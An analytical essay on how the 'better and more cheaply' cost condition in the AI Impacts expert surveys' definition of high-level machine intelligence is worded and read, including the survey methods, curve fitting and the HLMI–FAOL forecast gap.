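# How the "better and more cheaply" clause is read in expert surveys on human-level AI

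## The survey question and the words at issue

In the recurring Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks AI researchers when machines will outperform people at work. The survey's main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). In 2023, the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey then instructs respondents to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

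The words "more cheaply than human workers" are a cost condition, a limit on what the AI may cost if it is to meet the milestone. People usually discuss "human-level AI" without such a limit, and the condition is easy to omit when quoting only the date.

### What each part of the definition requires

On the ordinary reading, "unaided" excludes work that a machine and a person do together. A program that drafts a contract for a lawyer to correct does not count, even if it saves the lawyer a lot of time. AI Impacts does not explain the word further to respondents.

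"Every task" is the most demanding phrase. It is not limited to desk work, so plumbing and surgery count along with programming, and a single task that machines cannot do better and more cheaply is enough to delay HLMI. The cost condition also applies to every task. If machines could do 99 per cent of tasks very cheaply, but the remaining one per cent needed a robot that costs more than the worker it replaces, HLMI would still not have arrived.

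To satisfy "better and more cheaply", a machine has to beat human workers on both quality and cost; matching them on either is not enough. A machine that diagnoses illness better than a physician but costs three times as much fails, as does a cheap machine translator that makes more mistakes than a human one. The definition doesn't specify the human workers' wage, country or level of skill, or whether "cheaply" refers only to the cost of running a machine or also to a share of the cost of developing it. Respondents who take the cost condition seriously have to decide these points themselves.

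AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) links quality and cost in two different ways. A later question asks about machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", explained in brackets as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Low cost alone can therefore make a machine "better" in that question, whereas the HLMI definition treats cost as a separate requirement.

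Without the jury exception, machines would by definition be unable to do "every task", since some roles go to humans because they are human. The exception has no bearing on price, and respondents have to judge for themselves whether it also covers roles such as priest or live musician.

"Feasibility, not adoption" means that the HLMI date does not depend on whether anyone uses the machines. Hospitals may refuse them, regulators may forbid them, and firms may take decades to reorganise around them without affecting the date. Read literally, the wording makes cost part of feasibility, so the machines must be able to do the work more cheaply than people.

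The survey also uses "feasible" in another sense. A narrow task such as folding laundry counts as feasible if a lab with top-level resources could get a machine to do it in under a year, if it chose to. This definition sets no limit on price relative to wages. In the 2022 questionnaire it comes well after the HLMI question, so it is very unlikely to have influenced the HLMI answers, but it shows that the survey team could ask about capability without asking about wages. There is also a smaller ambiguity in the HLMI answer boxes, where respondents give the probability of HLMI "existing". That word suggests a machine somebody has built, whereas "feasibility" suggests one that somebody could build.

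### The same cost words in the question about jobs

Other respondents get a question about occupations instead of tasks. In the survey, an occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and ..." than people. The jury exception and the feasibility instruction apply here too.

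Before reaching the FAOL question, respondents give forecasts for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and forecast that one. By that point they have read the cost words twice, whereas someone answering the HLMI question has read them once. Unlike the FAOL question, the HLMI question includes the assumption that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption".

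FAOL forecasts are decades later than HLMI forecasts, but this gap cannot show how the cost condition affects the answers, because both definitions contain it. A clean test would ask one random group the HLMI question as it stands and another the same question without "and more cheaply", which the ESPAI does not do.

### Who answers

AI Impacts sends its survey invitations to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in one leading journal.

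| Wave | Researchers invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at the 2015 NeurIPS (then NIPS) and ICML conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR | 2,778 | 15% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 figures, and its one-sentence definition of HLMI already uses the current wording about cost. In 2023 the team found addresses for about 20,000 authors, offered each $50 or an equivalent reward, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Widening the pool from two venues to six seems to have made little difference, since the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held views very close to those of the full sample.

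Most questions go to a random subset of respondents, which keeps the survey to about 15 minutes. The 2023 HLMI forecast is therefore based on answers from 1,714 people, and the FAOL forecast on answers from 774. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these experts in AI research may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's course. This caution is relevant to the cost condition. The respondents study something close to whether a machine can do a job, but whether it can do the job for less than the going wage also depends on hardware prices, energy and pay, about which they may know no more than other educated people.

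There was a fourth wave in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, posted by its leader Katja Grace on 31 October 2025, described the results as "coming soon", but none appeared to be public by early December 2026. The latest public ESPAI forecasts therefore date from October 2023.

Grace wrote in the same post that the team had used "almost entirely identical questions every year", apart from new questions and small updates to task descriptions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also describes nearly all the 2023 questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The cost condition was very probably unchanged in 2024, but only the questionnaire could confirm this.

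### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a date and a probability for the arrival of HLMI, using one of two framings that is assigned at random and kept throughout the survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents state how many years will pass before HLMI has a 10 per cent, a 50 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of existing. In the fixed-years framing, they state how likely HLMI is to exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other milestones use 50 years instead of 40. This difference began as a mistake, and the team kept it so that the survey waves would stay comparable.

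The fixed-years framing produces later dates, although the two formats should in principle agree because respondents in both give points on the same curve of HLMI probability over time. The team combines both groups in the published forecast.

To get from three points to a full curve, the analysts use the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. One sets the shape and the other stretches the curve along the time axis. If *F(t)* is the curve's probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years, and the respondent has assigned probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ to times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the analysts choose the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

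(*p*₁ − *F(t*₁*)*)² + (*p*₂ − *F(t*₂*)*)² + (*p*₃ − *F(t*₃*)*)²

Two imaginary respondents illustrate the procedure. Each gives the median raw answers to the 2023 HLMI question in one framing. Adamczewski (2024) tabulated these medians from the survey data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Respondent A, in the fixed-probabilities group, gives HLMI a 10 per cent chance within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 50. Respondent B, in the fixed-years group, puts the chance at 10 per cent within 10 years, 30 per cent within 20 and 50 per cent within 40.

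A gamma curve with a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years comes within one percentage point of each of A's answers. B's answers fit less well. The closest curve gives roughly 13, 27 and 51 per cent where B wrote 10, 30 and 50.

The analysts then average the curves year by year. At 20 years, A's curve stands at 50 per cent and B's at 27, so the average is about 39. The average reaches 50 per cent after about 27 years, when A's curve is at about 65 per cent and B's at 36, and that is the "50 per cent year" of this two-person survey. The same procedure applied to 1,714 people gives a 50 per cent year of 2047.

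The analysts made choices that the respondents never saw. A gamma curve generally cannot pass through three given points, and Adamczewski found that some individual fits were very poor, matching two answers but passing far from the third. Using more flexible curves barely changed the combined forecast, while taking the median of the curves instead of the mean made a larger difference. The analysts also had to assign a number to answers of "never", and in 2023 they used 100 million years. A researcher could reasonably answer "never" while thinking that machines will eventually be able to do everything, if they also think some task will always be cheaper to give to a person. The data would not distinguish that researcher from one who doubts that machines will ever be able to do the work.

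The same problem affects ordinary answers. Suppose three researchers each write "20 years" for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI. The first expects capable machines in 10 years, but thinks prices will have to fall for another decade before the machines cost less than human workers. The second thinks the machines will be cheap as soon as they work. The third has not thought about price at all. Their curves are identical, so fitting or averaging cannot separate them afterwards. Some respondents see an optional box for comments on how they interpreted the question, but the forecast uses only the numbers.

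If respondents applied the full definition, 2047 is a forecast of when machines will be able to do what people do for less than people would be paid. Human-level AI at any cost could then come earlier but not later, since any machine that meets the stricter standard also meets the looser one. If most respondents disregarded the words about cost, 2047 is closer to a forecast of capability alone, and machines might not undercut wages on every task until some time later.

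## The case for taking the cost condition as written

Katja Grace helped write the HLMI definition and ran the first survey, in 2016, with John Salvatier and three academic collaborators. By then she had been pointing out for more than a year that "human-level AI" is ambiguous about price. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, called this "one big ambiguity" in the term. It could mean a machine that does tasks as well as a human at any price, or one that does them as well as a human at the price of a human. Grace thought these "quite different, especially in their immediate social implications".

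Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, wrote that a machine that reproduces human thinking at any cost could plausibly appear years before one that does so for what a human costs, and that the earlier machine should arguably be much less exciting for the economy. People often imagine both arriving together, Grace wrote, seemingly because they lack the concepts to tell them apart. That explains why a survey would include a cost condition, but respondents in 2016 who also conflated the two could easily have overlooked the words "and more cheaply".

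On its reference page about human-level AI, AI Impacts (2014) distinguishes AI that is human-level at any cost from AI that is human-level at human cost, and relates each to different questions. Human-level at any cost is what matters for how people will react to such a machine, or whether it would use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction. A single machine might be enough for that, however much it costs to run. Human-level at human cost is what matters for AI replacing workers, very fast economic growth, and an "intelligence explosion" that grows out of legitimate AI development. A machine that costs far more than a person is unlikely to bring about any of these, because employers and laboratories would usually do better to hire people.

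In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues gave an economic reason for the definition just before stating it, writing that there would be profound social consequences if all tasks were "more cost effectively accomplished by machines". They also called their definition "more demanding" than the one in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only that a machine do most professions at least as well as a typical human. They argued that, other things being equal, surveys with less demanding definitions should produce earlier dates. This argument works only if respondents adjust their dates to the wording.

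The team had motives other than price, and price may not have been the main one. The same paper describes the team's goal as capturing "widely-discussed notions" of human-level and general AI, which people usually discuss without mentioning price, and it mentions cost-effectiveness only in brackets. Grace, who compiled AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), explained there that the team changed the older definition partly because it feared people had taken it to mean a fairly low level of performance, which is a concern about ability.

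*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) notes that the 2016 respondents saw the full definition again, including the cost condition, before they judged whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity. The reminder probably came too late to affect the dates, since the timing questions came first, and it doesn't show what respondents had in mind. But the question as written clearly includes cost, so a researcher who gave a date for AI at any cost answered a different question.

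### Four machines

The table applies the definition to a single task and sets the result beside the two looser ideas of human-level AI.

| Machine | HLMI standard | Human-level at any cost | Human-level at human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper than the worker | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Better, but costs $10 billion a year | Fails | Meets it | Fails |
| Much cheaper, but slightly worse | Fails | Fails, if the work must be as good | Fails, if the work must be as good |
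| Equal in quality and price | Fails | Meets it | Meets it |

AI Impacts asks whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour at a cost of $10 billion a year counts as human-level. The same money would pay 200,000 people $50,000 each. The AI fails the HLMI definition, however capable it is, because it costs more than human workers at any reasonable wage.

A machine that is cheaper than a human but does worse work is harder to judge. AI Impacts imagines AI replacing all hairdressers by giving very cheap haircuts that are slightly worse in some respect. If slightly worse work disqualifies a machine, AI could replace everyone without ever being "human-level". Otherwise, somebody has to decide how much worse is acceptable. AI Impacts argues that it is too generous to count anything a buyer would prefer to a human's work, because many machines already pass that test.

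The HLMI definition excludes the machine in the haircut case, which makes it stricter than its creators' stated reason requires. Cost-effectiveness means value for money, so a large saving can make up for a small loss of quality, and a large gain in quality can justify a higher price. A surgical robot that costs twice as much as a surgeon but loses far fewer patients may be more cost-effective, yet it would not meet the HLMI standard. Machines could therefore take over most paid work before HLMI arrives, with some tasks going to cheaper but slightly worse machines and others to better but more expensive ones.

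In most cases it hardly matters whether a machine must do better than the worker or only as well. But people already do some simple tasks perfectly, such as switching off a lamp, and no machine could do those better. Under a completely literal reading, a single such task would make HLMI impossible. Respondents therefore have to relax "better" a little, perhaps to "at least as well", or count speed and reliability as part of quality. They have no similar reason to relax the cost condition, since a machine can almost always become cheaper.

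### The last task sets the date

Because the definition covers "every task", HLMI arrives when the last task meets both requirements. For each task *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the capability date, the year from which machines can do the task better than people. Let *c*ᵢ be the cost date, the year from which the hardware, energy and materials for the task cost less than a human worker. The date of HLMI, *T*, is then

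*T* = maxᵢ max(*a*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ)

The inner maximum is the later of the two dates for each task, and the outer maximum is the latest of those dates across all tasks. Three invented tasks illustrate this.

| Task | Capability date | Cost date | Better and cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a contract | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Diagnosing a rare illness | 2033 | 2036 | 2036 |
| Repairing a roof | 2040 | 2046 | 2046 |

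If these were the only tasks in the world, HLMI would arrive in 2046. Machines could do all the tasks by 2040, so the cost condition adds six years, entirely because of the price of roofing robots.

Now suppose that roofing robots become cheap enough in 2038 but good enough only in 2040. Roof repair, and with it the whole list, then meets the standard in 2040. Diagnosis still becomes cheap enough three years after it becomes good enough, but that delay no longer affects the HLMI date. In general, the HLMI date is *T* = max(*A*, *C*), where *A* is the latest capability date and *C* is the latest cost date, so the cost condition delays HLMI only if *C* is later than *A*.

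This makes it harder to tell whether respondents noticed the cost condition. A researcher might read the definition carefully, expect the hardest task to be automated last, and expect computing and robots to be very cheap by then. That researcher would give the same date with or without the condition. If a survey without the cost words produced the same dates, people might have ignored the condition, or they might have considered it and decided it made no difference.

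The formula treats the dates as certain, whereas respondents give probabilities. Suppose a respondent sees a 60 per cent chance that machines will be capable of every task by 2050 and, if they are, an 80 per cent chance that they will also be cheaper at every task. The chance of HLMI by 2050 is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, so a modest doubt about price is enough to delay the year in which HLMI reaches a 50 per cent chance until after 2050.

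Grace argued in a 2015 post that skills develop at different rates, so an AI that finally has every human skill will be far beyond human level in many of them. Likewise, by the time machines become cheap enough at the last task, they will probably have been cheaper than people at most other tasks for years.

AI Impacts itself regarded a requirement to replace people in all economically useful skills as "too high a bar" for what most people care about. Its example was a small group of customers who simply prefer human waiters, which would make little difference. The survey's exception for tasks where being human is an advantage arguably removes such cases, but there is no matching exception for tasks where humans are merely cheap. If people somewhere will do a task well for almost nothing, and machines cannot undercut them, HLMI has not been achieved.

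### What "more cheaply" leaves open

How respondents fill the gaps in the cost condition can matter a great deal, as development costs show. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to develop a system that then costs one cent per use. Development adds another cent per use if it is spread over 100 billion uses, but $1,000 if it is spread over a million. Counting it would hardly affect common tasks such as translation, but a rare task might never repay the cost of teaching a machine to do it. AI Impacts asks about "running costs" on its reference page, which suggests that its researchers meant the cost of operating a machine, but the survey has no instruction to leave development out.

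Wages raise a similar problem, because a machine that costs $8 an hour is cheaper than a worker paid $30 but not one paid $2. On the strictest reading, the machine must be cheaper than the cheapest person anywhere who can do the work. The wording also leaves open whether the machine has to beat the same person on both quality and cost. A robot surgeon might need to outperform an average surgeon for less than an average surgeon's pay, or it might need to outperform the best surgeon in the world for less than the lowest-paid one earns, which is a much higher standard.

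The cost date also depends on when the wage is measured. Widespread automation could lower wages, as people who have lost other jobs compete for the remaining tasks. A machine that was cheaper than a worker one year might then be more expensive the next, and the cost date would move further away even as machines improved. Wages could also rise if the economy grows quickly and a few tasks still need people, which would bring the cost date closer. The instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" gives some support to using wages from before automation, because respondents following it would set aside what happens once employers use the machines. Few respondents are likely to have considered this in a survey of about 15 minutes.

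The definition of HLMI also doesn't mention speed, so respondents have to decide whether a slow machine can be "better". A machine might do a job well and for very little money but take a month over what a person does in an hour. AI Impacts' reference page mentions both speed and cost when it describes AI that can reproduce a human "at any cost and speed". The 2016 questionnaire also specifies speed in one of its narrow tasks, which is to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".

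The last gap in the HLMI definition is that it does not specify how many machines there must be. AI Impacts asked in 2014 whether human-level AI must be available in some particular quantity or price range. If chips are scarce, the first thousand machines may be cheaper than workers while the ten-millionth is not.

These gaps make the cost condition vague, but it still rules out some machines. Two careful respondents could disagree about a machine that costs slightly less than an American worker and slightly more than an Indian one, but a machine that costs a thousand times as much as either clearly fails the condition. The condition therefore matters most to people who expect the first fully capable machines to be extremely expensive.

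### "Vastly more capable or vastly cheaper"

The survey's later question about "vastly better" machines, which mentions cheapness in parentheses, dates from 2016. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist and then estimate the chance of such machines within two years and within thirty years of its arrival.

The mention of price looks deliberate. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, had asked a similar question with the same two time limits, but only about machines that surpass "the performance of any human in most professions". AI Impacts kept its bracketed mention of price word for word in its 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median answer for two years was 10 per cent in all three waves, while the median for thirty years was 50 per cent in 2016 and 60 per cent in 2022 and 2023.

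So the survey team consistently treated price as one way machines can surpass people. That supports a literal reading of the HLMI definition, which comes from the same questionnaire. But the respondents' answers are evidence against that reading. Elsewhere in the 2016 survey, the team told some respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the previous ten years. At that rate, it would become 8,000 times cheaper (20 × 20 × 20) in thirty years. HLMI is already cheaper than human workers when it arrives, so if its costs followed hardware prices, it would almost certainly be "vastly cheaper" thirty years later. Someone who took that phrase literally should have given a probability well above 50 or 60 per cent, unless they expected the trend to end or robot bodies, energy and materials to keep costs up.

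Those are reasonable doubts, and AI researchers know that hardware trends can slow. But it seems at least as likely that many respondents pictured a vastly more intelligent machine and passed over the alternative in the bracket. The two-year answers don't help decide between these explanations, because hardware prices would not even halve in two years at the 2016 rate.

### How the results lost the cost condition

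The survey team often leave price out when they summarise their findings. In the abstract of the paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues report a 50 per cent chance of AI "outperforming humans in all tasks" within 45 years. The abstract doesn't mention cost, though the body of the paper gives the full definition. The paper also describes the follow-up question as being about AI performing "vastly better than humans in all tasks", and omits the bracketed words about cheapness.

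Grace and colleagues also leave out the cost condition in the later paper's abstract, where they give the 2047 date as a forecast of "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task". A section heading in the paper refers to "human-level performance", as does AI Impacts' blog post about the 2023 results. The cost condition still appears in the paper's formal definitions of HLMI and FAOL, and in the glossary on AI Impacts' page about the 2023 survey.

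The later abstract drops the cost condition but keeps the word "unaided" and the assumption that science continues undisrupted, so lack of space cannot fully explain the omission. "Outperforming" could include doing the work for less money, but few readers would understand it that way. VentureBeat, a technology news site, repeated the phrase about machines outperforming humans in every possible task when it covered the survey.

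The abstracts are weak evidence about the respondents, who answered before the abstracts were written, but better evidence about the survey team. Grace had warned in 2015 that people confuse human-level AI at any cost with human-level AI at human cost, yet the abstracts, the team's most widely read sentences about the results, make the two easy to confuse.

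## The case that respondents answer a looser question

If the survey team can sum up HLMI without mentioning price, respondents may also think of it without considering price. On this view, a researcher who reads the HLMI question forms a general idea of human-level AI and gives the date they associate with it, without checking each condition in the definition. The words "and more cheaply" would then hardly affect the answers.

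The main evidence for this view is the gap of many decades between the forecasts for HLMI, which covers every task, and FAOL, which covers every occupation.

### The gap between tasks and jobs

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 (1,714 answers on HLMI, 774 on FAOL) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

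These dates come from Grace and colleagues' journal paper on the 2023 survey, and some differ slightly from earlier publications. The paper on the 2016 survey put FAOL 122 years away, which would be 2138. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, first reported the machine-learning researchers' HLMI date as 2059. The 2024 wave has no row because AI Impacts' public announcement of its results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives no date for HLMI or FAOL.

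The two forecasts also moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

In its account of the 2016 survey, AI Impacts wrote that HLMI is "logically required to be after" FAOL. Doing an occupation is itself a long and complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Machines might be able to do every occupation, though, and still fail at some task that is nobody's job. The probability of HLMI by any given year should therefore be no higher than the probability of FAOL, but respondents' forecasts put it higher.

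Combining an occupation's tasks and deciding what to do next are tasks too, which answers the objection that a machine might manage each task separately without being able to combine them. Grace and colleagues are a little more cautious than AI Impacts was in 2016, and write that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close.

The cost condition doesn't reverse the order either. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, each costing $10 in a worker's time, and a machine does nine of them for $2 each and the tenth for $40. The machine does the whole job for $58 instead of $100, so the occupation meets the cost condition, but HLMI has not been reached because a worker still does the tenth task more cheaply.

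The 2016 answers are inconsistent even for a single job. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance within 40 years, but the median for AI researcher as an occupation was 50 years. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so it cannot arrive while people are still better or cheaper at AI research.

These contradictions appear between groups of respondents. AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so the people who forecast HLMI and those who forecast FAOL should hold similar views on average. But hardly anyone is asked both questions, so few respondents have a chance to notice the conflict.

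The gap also appears in the medians of respondents' answers, before any curve-fitting. The 2016 medians come from AI Impacts and the 2023 medians from Adamczewski.

| Median answer | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| 2016: chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| 2023: years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| 2023: chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Among respondents who answered in years, the gap between HLMI and FAOL was 50 years in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Among those who answered in probabilities, HLMI within 20 years was rated a thousand times as likely as FAOL in the first survey and 15 times as likely in the second.

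The published gap of 69 years is less reliable than these figures because it depends on extrapolation. In 2023 the fixed-years group gave FAOL a median chance of only 10 per cent within 50 years, the longest period in the question, so estimates for later dates come from the fitted curves. At the 10 per cent level, which requires less extrapolation, the 2023 curves are only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

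The gap also appears in different parts of the research community. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents with first degrees from Asia put HLMI 30 years away and FAOL about 104, while those with first degrees from North America put them 74 and about 169 years away.

### The same event, twice as far away

A second inconsistency appears between groups that read the same definition, including the same cost condition. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, and the fixed-years group gave it a 50 per cent chance within 34. In 2016 the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of 40 years for a 50 per cent chance, but respondents asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30 per cent.

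This framing effect cannot explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the gap appears in both formats. But it shows that answers can differ by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to what the words mean. A researcher could read the HLMI definition carefully, apply every condition, and still give a much later date in one format than in the other, so unstable answers do not prove careless reading.

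Adamczewski regards HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and combines them with equal weight, which gives a 50 per cent chance of full automation by 2073. That calculation also uses the median and the more flexible curves, but the date is later mainly because it includes the FAOL answers. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable".

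Most people who cite the survey never have to reconcile its HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the preprint on the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of these forecasts. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. Grace had acknowledged the imbalance in 2022, saying that the headline HLMI forecast "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

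### Explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues wrote in their January 2024 preprint that they did not know what caused the gap, and offered several possible explanations. In the October 2025 journal version, they kept two differences between the sets of questions as possible explanations: only the HLMI questions assume that science continues undisrupted, and only the FAOL questions come after questions about particular occupations. They also kept the general possibility that people see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the team does.

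The team cut two more specific ideas from the paper, both of which had come from testing the questions on people. One was that respondents think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. The other was that respondents take FAOL to require the adoption of AI. Authors shorten papers for many reasons, so the cut is weak evidence that the team had changed its mind.

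**Disruption.** Someone who expects a war or another catastrophe to halt research should give a later date for FAOL than for HLMI, because the HLMI question rules such events out. But catastrophe would have to be extremely likely. Treat HLMI and FAOL as the same event, and let *d* be the chance that disruption prevents it. Then

P(FAOL) = P(HLMI) × (1 − *d*)

The 2016 medians for the next 20 years, 0.01 per cent for FAOL and 10 per cent for HLMI, give a *d* of 99.9 per cent. The 2023 medians, 2 and 30 per cent, give about 93 per cent. Medians from separate groups need not obey this equation exactly, and the averaged curves give a less extreme result. In Adamczewski's recalculation, FAOL reaches 20 per cent in 2051, when HLMI is slightly above 50 per cent, so *d* is about 60 per cent. Even that figure would mean researchers think it more likely than not that catastrophe will stop AI research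 by the middle of the century.

The explanation also requires respondents to read very closely. HLMI respondents would have to notice the assumption and exclude the risk of catastrophe from their estimates. FAOL respondents never see the assumption, so they would have to think of the risk themselves and include it. Few respondents are likely to have done this in a short survey, and if many did, they were reading carefully enough to notice the words about cost as well.

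In 2016, respondents forecast the automation of individual occupations before they forecast FAOL. The median times to a 50 per cent chance of automation were 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. Respondents also chose an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and the median for it was 100 years. The median for FAOL was 90 years.

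The FAOL forecast is close to the forecast for the hardest job, as it should be, since "all occupations" includes that job. "Every task" also requires respondents to consider the hardest case, but nothing in the HLMI question prompts them to, and the survey's narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, come too late to help. HLMI respondents may therefore have thought of typical tasks, which would make their dates too early for the definition they had read. This is probably the survey's best support for the looser reading, although it concerns the word "every" rather than "cheaply".

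Even the FAOL respondents were not consistent. FAOL cannot arrive before the automation of the occupation that a respondent has just named, yet the median for FAOL was ten years earlier than the median for that occupation. Unless a few skipped answers distorted the medians, some respondents must have given an earlier date for FAOL than for the occupation they named. Similarly, respondents who had studied in Asia expected full automation in about 104 years but the automation of AI research in 109.

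**Physical work.** If "tasks" suggests thinking and typing while "occupations" suggests plumbing and nursing, the gap would reflect slow progress in robotics. The other 2023 answers do not fit this well. Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that respondents had named as among the last to go, and these were the five largest groups:

| Occupational group | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
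| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Healthcare and some of the arts involve a lot of physical work, but the two largest groups consist mostly of intellectual work, and construction and repair are not in the top five. Respondents also expected a robot to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, compared with 93 years for FAOL. The two forecasts are not strictly comparable, because the wiring question is only about what a well-resourced lab could achieve and includes no comparison to wages. Still, 76 years is a long time for such a robot to become cheaper than an electrician.

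The name "full automation of labor" (FAOL) suggests an economy where machines do all the work, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" suggests a property of a machine. Respondents could have confused the two ideas despite the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Specialists with more time to check have made this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the reading the instruction rules out.

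On this explanation, researchers expect employers to take about seven decades to fully replace people with machines that are already better and cheaper at every job. That seems slow, though regulation and public resistance could delay automation in some occupations for a long time.

The spread of answers fits with FAOL respondents having read the question in different ways. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people who thought FAOL almost impossible by then and another who thought it almost certain. HLMI forecasts show no such split. Some FAOL respondents may have been thinking of feasibility and others of adoption, but people who read the question the same way could also disagree this strongly about the future.

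If respondents did read adoption into FAOL, they disregarded an explicit instruction that appears alongside the cost condition, so they may have disregarded the cost condition too. However, respondents who imagined real employers replacing workers may have thought about cost anyway, because employers consider it.

In machine learning, a task is often a well-defined problem with a dataset and a score, such as translating sentences or labelling images. AI researchers who use the word this way at work may have read "every task" as "every problem of the kind we test systems on". The ordinary meaning of "every task" also covers running companies and governments, and the vaguer responsibilities of an occupation, such as choosing which problem deserves attention, winning over colleagues, or answering for a decision years later.

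This explanation fits the list of last occupations better than the one about physical work, because research and management are hard to divide into well-defined problems. It also combines with the effect of question order, because respondents who have just thought about an AI researcher's whole job are reminded of what such problems leave out. Together, the two explanations seem the most likely source of most of the gap, though the survey data cannot separate them.

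### What the gap can show about cost

On the looser-question view, the HLMI and FAOL questions must bring different ideas to mind, through their names, the word "task" or "occupation", and the examples that come first. If respondents instead had one general idea of human-level AI and gave its date whatever the definition said, they would give the same date for both questions, so the gap counts against that simpler version. Respondents would then notice some features of a question and miss others, and the cost condition could be one they notice or one they miss.

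Since both definitions contain the same cost words, a small model helps to show how little the gap can reveal about them. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the average times respondents would give for HLMI and FAOL if they ignored cost, and let *D* be the number of years that the cost condition adds for someone who applies it. Let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be the shares of respondents who apply it in each group. Then

HLMI forecast = *A*₁ + *k*₁*D*

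FAOL forecast = *A*₂ + *k*₂*D*

Gap = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) + (*k*₂ − *k*₁)*D*

Suppose *A*₁ is 15 years, *A*₂ is 65 and *D* is 10. If nobody applies the cost condition, the forecasts are 15 and 65 years. If everybody does, they are 25 and 75. The gap is 50 years in both cases. As long as the two groups consider cost to the same extent, we can't infer that extent from the gap.

Another question in the survey gives the looser reading some independent support. It asks how long a respondent has worked in their area of AI, and what fraction *f* of the distance from its state at that time to "roughly human level abilities" the area has covered since. At a constant pace, the time remaining is

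years worked × (1 − *f*) / *f*

If a researcher has seen a quarter of the distance to roughly human-level ability covered in six years, the rest would take 18 years at the same rate. The question does not mention cost or wages. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The HLMI forecast is thus much closer to this projection than to the FAOL forecast, which has the same cost condition as HLMI.

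The similarity between 19 and 24 years is what one would expect if HLMI respondents were thinking mainly about ability, but it could easily be a coincidence. The projection concerns one research area at a time, counts only software, and comes from arithmetic that respondents did not see. It also assumes that progress does not speed up, although 60 per cent of respondents reported faster progress in the second half of their time in their area.

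### Whether naming jobs makes people think of wages

It is plausible that FAOL respondents applied the cost condition more often than HLMI respondents did. In the paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues described FAOL as a question that "emphasized consequences for employment". A surgeon or a truck driver has a salary that respondents can compare with the price of a machine, while "every task" brings no particular sum to mind. If only the FAOL group thought about pay, the cost condition would explain some of the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates, and the HLMI date would be close to a forecast of capability alone.

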